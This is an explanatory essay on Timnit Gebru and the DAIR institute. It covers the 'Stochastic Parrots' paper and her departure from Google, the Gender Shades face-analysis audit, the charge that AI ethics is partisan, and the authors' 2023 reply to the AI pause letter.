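# Timnit Gebru and DAIR on the aims of AI ethics

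## What did "Stochastic Parrots" argue, and how did Gebru leave Google?

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms that AI systems and their makers cause to people, such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and a lack of accountability. Critics say the field is a progressive political project. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the field's best-known figures, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded, reject this and say they study documented harms to people with little power. They say ideology drives the people who warn of a future superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human.

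Several terms recur in the dispute. Fairness research is the part of AI ethics that measures and tries to reduce differences in how systems treat groups of people. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Many people in AI safety worry most about existential risk, which here means the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control over the future. "Political" is the most ambiguous term, since it can mean either partisan, serving a party or political camp, or value-laden, resting on judgments about what matters. People in opposing camps may well share those judgments.

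### Gebru and her institute

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and left at 15, after war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea. She reached the United States as a refugee the next year. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that she went to Stanford, worked on audio circuitry at Apple, and returned to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision. There she and her collaborators identified 22 million cars in Google Street View images of 200 American cities and used them to estimate who lived in each neighbourhood. She also compared the cars with crime data. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program widely used in American courts to predict reoffending made more false predictions about Black defendants than about white ones. The program's maker disputed the analysis, but the report led Gebru to wonder whether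 her own crime data reflected biased policing.

That year she co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. In 2018 she co-wrote Gender Shades, a study of errors in commercial face-analysis software. She joined Google the same year, and she and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team of about a dozen people.

Gebru left Google in December 2020 and opened DAIR exactly a year later. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth", and that researchers can prevent its harms if they start from the people it affects. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) put the starting budget at $3.7 million. The money came from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. A critic may fairly note that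 several of these funders also back progressive causes, but a funder's leanings are weak evidence of whether a finding is accurate. In Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, Gebru said that most of the grants came without restrictions, but that she wanted other income so that DAIR would not start catering to its funders.

DAIR's projects are mostly about data, labour and language. Raesetje Sefala, its first research fellow, built a set of satellite images for studying how apartheid still shapes South African settlement. Milagros Miceli studied data annotators, the workers who label examples for AI systems to learn from. In Bulgaria she found Syrian refugees working from English instructions, though most spoke Levantine Arabic. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, data workers investigate their own working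 conditions. DAIR also belongs to the Huniki Federation, a group of African developers. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages*, the group is making translation and speech tools for languages such as Twi, Amharic and isiZulu.

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize that the philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), the Right Livelihood foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", alongside a Pakistani human rights lawyer, a Georgian legal group and a movement of women farmers in Southern Africa. Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported that the foundation's director,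 Ole von Uexkull, said the laureates were rewriting rules that "autocrats, patriarchs and Silicon Valley's most powerful men" had thought were theirs to write. This is the political language of an admirer, and Gebru's own claims need to be read separately from it.

### The argument of the paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper at the centre of Gebru's break with Google, appeared in March 2021 at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Press reports on the 2020 draft counted six or seven authors, most of them at Google, but the published version lists four, none with a Google affiliation. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major give the University of Washington as their affiliation, and Gebru gives Black in AI. The fourth is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a play on Margaret Mitchell's name, with the affiliation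 "The Aether".

"Stochastic Parrots" is about large language models, which engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. These models were growing fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Google's Switch-C then passed 1.5 trillion. Bender and colleagues asked whether the gains justified the downsides, and who bore them.

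"Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money used to train language models. An earlier team had estimated that training a translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The same team estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. Costs like these shut out poorer laboratories. However, the 284-tonne estimate was for an unusually wasteful procedure. A single training run of a basic BERT model took about as much energy as one flight across America.

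"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that climate change hits poor and marginalised communities first, while the benefits of language technology go mostly to people who are already well off. It asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan whom floods had recently affected, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. A few hundred tonnes of carbon dioxide is a tiny share of world emissions, so the argument has to rest on the trend. The paper cited a 300,000-fold rise in six years in the computing used for the largest models. The conclusion also needs a moral premise about who may impose harm on whom, which many people would accept but measurement can't establish.

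The longest part of the argument concerns training text. It is easy to assume that text from the whole web represents everybody. The authors traced how the sample narrows at each stage:

- Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write more of the text.
- Particular sources are narrower still. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.
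- Harassment drives some groups off the large sites. One researcher had documented cases in which Twitter suspended the targets of death threats and left the senders' accounts alone.
- Software that collects pages by following links tends to miss small communities with few links pointing to them, such as blogs by older people about ageism.
- Filters remove more. The makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and with them some text from gay and transgender communities.

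"Stochastic Parrots" called the result a "hegemonic" viewpoint, the outlook of dominant groups, which a model then repeats and may amplify. The paper went further and stated that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. Its evidence was the demographics above and counts of dubious material in GPT-2's data, including 63,000 documents from forums that Reddit had banned. It did not compare the views in the text with those of the public, so this stronger claim is an inference, though a plausible one. The paper also warned of "value-lock", in which social movements change how people speak but a model trained on older text keeps the older usage until somebody pays to retrain it.

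"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that large datasets create "documentation debt". If a company gathers more text than anyone can describe, nobody can later find out what is in it, trace a harm to its source or hold anyone to account.

The title comes from the last step of the argument. When people read fluent text, they automatically imagine a writer who means something by it. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model is exposed only to the form of language, not to the intentions behind it, so the reader supplies the meaning. They called such a model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats sounds without knowing what they mean. The paper described systems up to GPT-3, and later models have cast the most doubt on its claim about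 understanding. Its arguments about cost and data do not depend on that claim.

"Stochastic Parrots" uses the metaphor to warn against misplaced trust. It gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The case dates from 2017, before the very large models, so it illustrates trust in fluent output better than the risks of size. The paper also cites researchers who had shown how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with imaginary sympathisers, and others who had extracted personal information from a model's training data.

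"Stochastic Parrots" proposes milder remedies than its title suggests, and it does not ask for a ban on large language models. It recommends that researchers report energy use, budget for documentation from the start, and collect only as much text as they can document. Before building a system, they should imagine that it has failed and work out why, and they should consult the people it could hurt. The paper also considers the objection that larger models might improve automatic captions for deaf people. It replies that there are other ways to improve captions, and that if large models did prove necessary, developers could watermark synthetic text and governments could regulate its use.

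Much of this was already in print. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which had won a best-paper award, had a substantial section on bias and environmental impact.

### Two weeks in late 2020

Gebru says she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began, and later sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She told MIT Technology Review that she had deliberately included people who build large language models and people likely to disagree. The draft passed internal review and went to the conference.

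On Thursday 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, summoned Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, as reported by Simonite, the unnamed reviewers complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also said that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked what she could revise. On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

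On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after she had time to settle her team.

The second email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list named after the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Most of it is about diversity. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents on the subject, since managers faced no consequences for ignoring them, and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside. She called the order to retract the paper another case of "silencing marginalized voices".

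Google replied on Wednesday 2 December. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, in Simonite's account, adding that parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". A Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, attributes the reply to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard the news from a member of her team. She announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. The next morning Dean told staff, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

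Gebru and Google agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Gebru did raise the possibility of leaving at a later date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google refused the conditions, made her departure effective that day, and cited her conduct as a reason for the haste. It would not have needed to do that if it were only accepting a resignation, so "fired" seems the better description. The reason is less clear. On its staff page, DAIR says that Google fired her "for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace", and does not mention the paper. Gebru said within two weeks that she did not think the outcome was just about the paper.

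### Dean's objections

Dean gave staff two reasons for rejecting the paper. The first was lateness. He wrote that the authors had shared it one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Gebru's colleagues replied in a public letter that the paper had been submitted after internal approval, according to Vice's *Google’s firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. Dean acknowledged in his email that somebody had approved it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, added that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft may still have been late, but these accounts suggest that Google held it to a standard it did not usually enforce. Le Roux, however, could speak only for his own submissions.

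Dean's second reason was that the draft ignored newer research showing that large models could be far more efficient and that bias could be reduced. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, based on a copy of the draft from Bender, answered that it had 128 references and cited work on shrinking models and measuring their bias. That answers the point about efficiency better than the point about bias, because measuring bias is different from reducing it. The published version of "Stochastic Parrots" discusses smaller models and energy-reporting tools, but it also says little about correcting bias in an existing model. It mainly reviews ways of detecting bias and then recommends better training data.

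Dean's criticism was therefore partly justified, but reviewers normally ask for missing references to be added. Gebru had asked in writing what to change, and Bender said she was very open to adding sources. Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names to be removed. Removing the names would not improve the literature review, but it would take Google's name off the criticism, which the company had commercial reasons to want. BERT helped run Google's search engine, and as Kahn noted, its cloud business gained whenever customers trained or ran large models on its machines.

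### Aftermath

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to investigate. Mitchell had been using a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying that she had copied confidential documents out of the company. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, Google announced changes to its diversity policies the same day, after a three-month review, and folded the Ethical AI team into a new centre for responsible AI.

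The episode is good evidence of corporate control of research. After someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, executives told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names, based on objections from people they would not identify. The paper was still published, but without Google's name on it. The Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin found another sign of tighter control. Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and political affiliation. Employees dated the policy to June, months before the dispute. Simonite compares AI with chemicals and mining, where independent experts distrust toxicity research funded by the industry. In AI, companies employed many of the leading researchers who studied the technology's harms.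 Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the field needed more independent money, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside oversight of technology companies, but she did not conclude that companies should stop doing such research. She also refused to treat universities as a clean alternative, since in her view they have the same racism and sexism.

The episode provides almost no evidence about the politics of AI ethics. Google would have had the same motive to bury a paper by a free-market economist who found its language models overpriced and badly documented, and a powerful company's dislike of the work does not make it accurate or impartial. What the field's members write and say is better evidence of its politics. Bender and colleagues state that turning contested ideas, such as what counts as sexual harassment, into software is "necessarily political", whichever definition the developers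 choose. Gebru said in the same December interview that the public needs to understand "the political nature of this work", and that scientists should bring their own point of view to it instead of pretending to have none. Gebru and her co-authors therefore openly accept that their work is value-laden. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that the paper takes one-sided political positions without presenting the alternatives. Whether the work is also partisan depends on which harms the field chooses to study, and on whether people outside the progressive camp would recognise them as harms.

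## Which harms does AI ethics study, and is that a partisan aim?

### The charge of progressive bias

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper and urged people to read it. He objected that size was the wrong target, since small language models can learn from bad text too. He also objected on political grounds that the authors, as he read them, wanted language models to reflect how they thought people ought to write rather than how people actually write, without admitting that this was an opinion. He called their beliefs "very much north-american and left-leaning".

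His best example is slurs. A model that has never seen a slur can't recognise one, so it would be little use for moderating a forum. Scholars who use language models to study a past society also need the training data to include that society's prejudices.

One reader replied under the post that the paper describes what could go wrong when a company shows the public a model's text, and doesn't prescribe how every model must behave. Goldberg added a note accepting that anyone who read it that way could agree with most of what both sides had written. The same reader pointed out that web text is a poor sample of how people write, so training on it does not produce the faithful model Goldberg wanted. That is a good reply, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors called such choices political without making the case for choosing differently.

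In February 2024 the argument turned to a commercial product, after Google's Gemini chatbot drew people of colour as America's founders and as Nazi soldiers. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini bias fiasco reminds us that AI is no smarter*. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the results ridiculous and was reminded of the falsified records in Orwell's *1984*. Mind Matters (2024) relayed a Free Press report in which former Google employees blamed the company's culture. One of them, an unnamed AI researcher, said the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

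Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague at Google, answered in Time that blaming AI ethics was wrong. She said people in the field start by listing the foreseeable ways the public will use a system, and historical scenes are an obvious case. She guessed Google had given too little power to the people who are good at this. Mitchell had left Google three years earlier and had her own quarrel with it, but the company's explanation fits hers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had adjusted Gemini to show a variety of people but had not allowed for requests where variety was clearly wrong.

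Mitchell also wrote that the developers seemed largely right to guard against showing too many white people, and she worried about giving the far right ammunition. The critics therefore have a point that the aim came from AI ethics researchers, who had spent years warning about image software that treats white people as the default. Google acted on this warning in every request, including those where it made no sense to do so.

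President Trump turned the complaint into policy in July 2025 with the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites the Gemini pictures, without naming the product, and requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The main ideology it excludes is "diversity, equity and inclusion", under which it lists ideas such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. The order covers what the government buys, not what researchers may study. However, Gebru's best-known measurements are based on intersectionality, the idea that categories such as race and sex have to be looked at in combination. Those measurements are a good test of whether an idea with a political label can produce a sound finding.

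### What Gender Shades measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini was then at MIT and Gebru at Microsoft. They first examined the collections of faces that researchers were already using to test such software. In one, which the US government had released, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin, so a program could fail badly on those women and still get an excellent overall score.

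They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elect many women, and their populations are towards either the dark or the light end of the range of skin colour. The portraits were also free to use. Most were taken face-on in decent light, which should have made the test easy.

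Racial categories differ from country to country, so Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale with six skin types, and a dermatologist made the final decisions. They counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They labeled sex based on names, titles and appearance.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the share of each group that the software got wrong.

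| Software | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's software was almost 94% accurate overall, but it got one darker-skinned woman in five wrong and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. People often misreport these results. The programs classified faces by sex and did not identify individuals, and the study grouped people by skin type rather than race. Dark skin alone did not always mean more errors, since Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. Even Gebru's later book chapter, *Race and Gender*, gives the highest error rate as 35.5% instead of the paper's 34.7%.

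Gebru uses a 1976 lawsuit to explain the reason for combining sex and skin type. Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be doing so because it hired both Black people and women. But the Black employees were men in the factory, and the women were white secretaries. Looking at race and sex separately hid the problem. An average error rate can also hide a problem, and people can see this from the arithmetic without holding a theory of oppression.

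To check whether the African portraits were just worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The programs still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. They made few or no mistakes on lighter-skinned people, but there were only 91 of them, so those figures are less certain than the ones for darker-skinned women.

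The study is weaker on causes, because none of the companies had disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that skin colour might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data. They had also deliberately picked countries at the two extremes of skin colour, so although their figures show that the software had a serious fault, they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail on, say, the American public.

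According to Gebru, Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months of publication. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which was not in the original study, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. Amazon executives attacked the work in blog posts. Gebru and Mitchell drafted a letter defending it, which 78 scientists signed, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The improvements are strong evidence that the original fault was real and fixable. They also show that publishing a company's error rates can lead it to improve its product without a new law.

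### Other harms, and how good the evidence is

Gebru and Denton (2024), in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, sort the harms of image software into five kinds. A product can work worse for some people, as in Gender Shades. It can also deny them jobs or loans, demean them in how it depicts them, help others abuse them, or damage society more widely. Gebru and Denton consider fairness research useful for only "a narrow segment" of these harms. Much of the rest is harder to quantify.

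Wrongful arrests are the clearest example of AI errors that harm people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Most of the other known wrongful arrests in the US involving face recognition were also of Black people.

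Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from matching a face to a name, so its results don't directly explain these arrests. Buolamwini and Gebru cite more relevant research from 2012, which found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30. They also cite an investigation which found that police were more likely to run searches on African Americans. More searches would produce more false matches even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Poor police work matters too, since officers are supposed to investigate a match before they arrest anyone.

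Software can also repeat the pattern of past policing. Gebru describes a study of Oakland, California, where a national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records of it were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A program trained on those records would send officers back to the same streets, where they would make more arrests and so produce more records. This criticism depends on the survey being more accurate than the police records, which seems likely for drug use, but a survey might not be more accurate for burglary or murder.

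The evidence on data workers is mostly testimony and reporting. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that people work day and night reading the worst output of systems like ChatGPT so that others never see it. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled such text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Since 2024, 35 people from 13 countries have taken part in DAIR's Data Workers' Inquiry, according to DCN's *Data Workers’ Inquiry receives Award of Distinction at Prix Ars Electronica 2026*. That many first-hand accounts can establish that abuses happen, but not how common they are, because workers with a grievance may be more likely to join.

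People who agree on a worker's exact wage could still disagree politically about it. A free-market economist might point out that the worker's other options paid less. In a 2022 essay for Noema magazine, Gebru, Milagros Miceli and Adrienne Williams argued that AI ethics should put support for workers' organising across borders at its centre, which is a recognisably left-wing remedy.

### Gebru on neutrality

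Gebru does not defend AI ethics as neutral. She writes in *Race and Gender* that "there are no such things as meritocracy and objectivity", and that scientists who consider themselves objective are slow to notice their own prejudices. She criticizes what feminist critics call "the view from nowhere", the belief that science finds truths without taking anyone's experience into account. In the abstract of a talk for Caltech's *Diverse Minds Seminar*, she blamed this belief for a hierarchy in machine learning that places physics above race and gender studies and gives low status to collecting and labelling data.

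Gebru made a similar argument about technology in *Through to Thriving*, where she told Navaroli (2025) that people learn to see each invention as the natural next step, when it really depends on "who is getting the resources to execute on what imagination". Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* announced her book as *The View from Somewhere*, a working title that replied to the view from nowhere. The book is now called *Deep Unlearning* and is due in February 2027. Her American publisher, Simon & Schuster, says it is as much about ideology as about technology. In Britain, Verso Books' *Deep Unlearning* has the subtitle "The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist". These descriptions are marketing, but Gebru herself calls the book a "memoir & manifesto" on her social media profile.

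Gebru holds that all research comes from a standpoint, including research by people who believe they have none. Someone who defends AI ethics as non-partisan is therefore giving their own interpretation, not hers.

The claim that there is no such thing as objectivity would be awkward for Gebru if taken literally, because Microsoft would then have had no reason to accept that its software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. But she does not act as if she believes it literally. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers test models on the data they trained them on. She was appealing to ordinary scientific standards, which apply to everyone.

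I would put the defensible version of her view this way: a researcher's life affects which questions she asks, and other people can still check her answers. → 

Gebru writes that she and Buolamwini, as Black women with different skin tones, drew on their own lives when they decided to compare skin types as well as sexes in Gender Shades. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test on the portraits. Readers can also check her writing for mistakes. For example, *Race and Gender* quotes two passages about "savage" peoples as coming from *On the Origin of Species*, but Darwin published them in *The Descent of Man*.

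Numbers may appeal to people in AI ethics partly because the field is under attack, and an error rate is harder to dismiss than a complaint. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people who work in or around technology and found that some AI ethics work uses quantification and scholarly authority while outsiders attack the field as an obstacle to progress.

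### Where values come in, and where party does

A conservative engineer who ran the same portraits through the same software in 2017 would have got the same error rates. But someone had to decide to compare people by sex and skin type rather than by age, disability or region. Someone also had to decide how much the errors mattered, which a count of errors can't settle. Gebru gives the example of Google Photos, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas. She says it mistook white people for whales just as often. Most people would still think the first mistake much worse, because racists have long compared Black people to apes.

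Values matter even more in the choice of remedy. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru asked for more varied test sets and for error rates broken down by group, which any company that wants its product to work could accept. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru goes further and argues that software that guesses a person's sex harms transgender people however accurate it is. That argument rests partly on a view of gender that many conservatives reject, and Gender Shades offers no evidence for it. Someone who accepts every figure in the table could conclude that companies should improve the software, that police should stop using it, or that nobody should build it.

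Politicians in both parties have worried about face recognition, which is some evidence that the concern is not partisan. Gebru notes that three Democrats, Kamala Harris, Cory Booker and Cedric Richmond, called for regulation of its use by police after the study came out. When Buolamwini testified to a House committee in May 2019, its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, was also alarmed by the technology, mainly because he feared government surveillance of citizens. People can also oppose wrongful arrests even if they disagree about race in America.

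Other parts of the field have a narrower following. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how deeply the "stochastic parrots" view of language models is embedded in left-wing discussion. The view's popularity on the left helps explain why conservatives see the field as belonging to the other side, but it doesn't make the view false or its authors partisan.

The critics' best remaining argument is that researchers who look only for harms to marginalised communities will tend to find only those harms, even if every measurement is correct. Gebru and Denton say openly that they want computer vision to serve those communities. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five commercial language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models tended to score Black men lower than equally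 qualified candidates, as Gebru might have predicted, but they scored women higher than men, which a researcher checking only for bias against women would have missed.

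## Why did the paper's authors reject the 2023 call to pause AI?

The dispute over which harms deserve attention made headlines in March 2023, when an open letter about the dangers of future AI cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

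The laboratories would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

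By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Nicanor Perlas, who won the Right Livelihood Award before Gebru did. A few early signatures were fake, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's.

The letter's first sentence claims that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works as that research, including "Stochastic Parrots". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. By that standard the citation was a mistake, because Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had written about the risks of systems that they did not consider intelligent, including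 the risk that people would think the systems were intelligent.

Other researchers cited in the footnote disagreed with each other. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety supported the letter and thought it sensible to prepare for unlikely events with terrible consequences.

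### The reply of 31 March

Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell answered the call together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which DAIR published. Not all four worked at DAIR, although *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) reported that they did. Mitchell was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Bender was at the University of Washington.

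Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, and they objected above all to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and shifts the blame for harm from a company to a machine, when accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

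The point about blame is a good one, and it applies to both strong and weak systems. A company that releases a program it can't control is still responsible. But the pause letter also included a call for liability for harm caused by AI, so the two sides disagreed more about language than about law on this point.

The statement also attributed the letter's focus to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Gebru and colleagues described the Future of Life Institute as broadly aligned with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", settle space and create trillions of digital people. None of this is in the letter. Its worst case, "loss of control of our civilization", would also be a disaster for people alive now, so nobody has to be a longtermist to fear it. The institute's philosophy may explain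 why it chose this cause, but doesn't show whether the danger is real.

Gebru and colleagues also complained that the letter ignored harms that were already happening. They listed three:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information
- the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality

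The complaint is right about workers and data, which the letter doesn't mention. It is overstated about synthetic media, since the letter asks whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The letter also says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, which touches on the concentration of power. The institute acknowledged harms in its FAQ, though this is easier than campaigning against them. It listed discrimination, effects on labour and the concentration of economic power among the harms of AI "of any capacity", and thanked the people who study them.

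Gebru recognized one of these harms only later. In VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*, she said that when she worked on the 2021 paper, she had not foreseen how many people companies would need to moderate toxic text.

In a footnote to their statement, Gebru and colleagues criticized the pause letter for naming eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had halted. They wrote that eugenics had done real harm since the nineteenth century and was still going on.

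When it came to remedies, the two documents overlapped more than the tone of the argument suggests.

| Proposal | Pause letter | Statement of 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or watermarks on synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Builders answer for harm their systems cause | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must disclose training data and model designs | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protection against exploitative labour practices | Not mentioned | Yes |
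| Independent audits | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Tracking of very large computing facilities | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Six-month halt to the largest training runs | Yes | Neither endorsed nor opposed |

Gebru and colleagues rejected the reasons for the pause, but they never argued that training should continue. They thought speed was the wrong question, because the race to build ever larger systems was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and companies could decide differently. They wanted regulation to shape those decisions, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output. They also did not want to leave the matter to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley.

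### The same criticism without the ideology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had criticised the letter two days earlier in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main problems with AI, but said the letter focused on a speculative version of each. They argued that anyone could already write propaganda and that the hard part was spreading it. They worried more about people relying on chatbots that get things wrong, companies profiting from the work of artists and badly paid labellers, and assistants that leak personal data.

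Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a pause would not work, because they expected capable models to become cheap and widespread. Treating AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning assumes that a few authorities can contain it. People can check the prediction about costs. The letter's supporters could answer that only a handful of companies could afford to train models beyond GPT-4, so pausing that training was feasible even if older models spread everywhere. Neither argument depends on beliefs about posthumans, so this is a better basis for disagreement than the charge of longtermism.

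Journalists began to describe a split between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender objected in a July 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, that the two had never been united. Research on discrimination and power in computing had its own history, and she complained that the people warning about existential risk had mostly not built on it.

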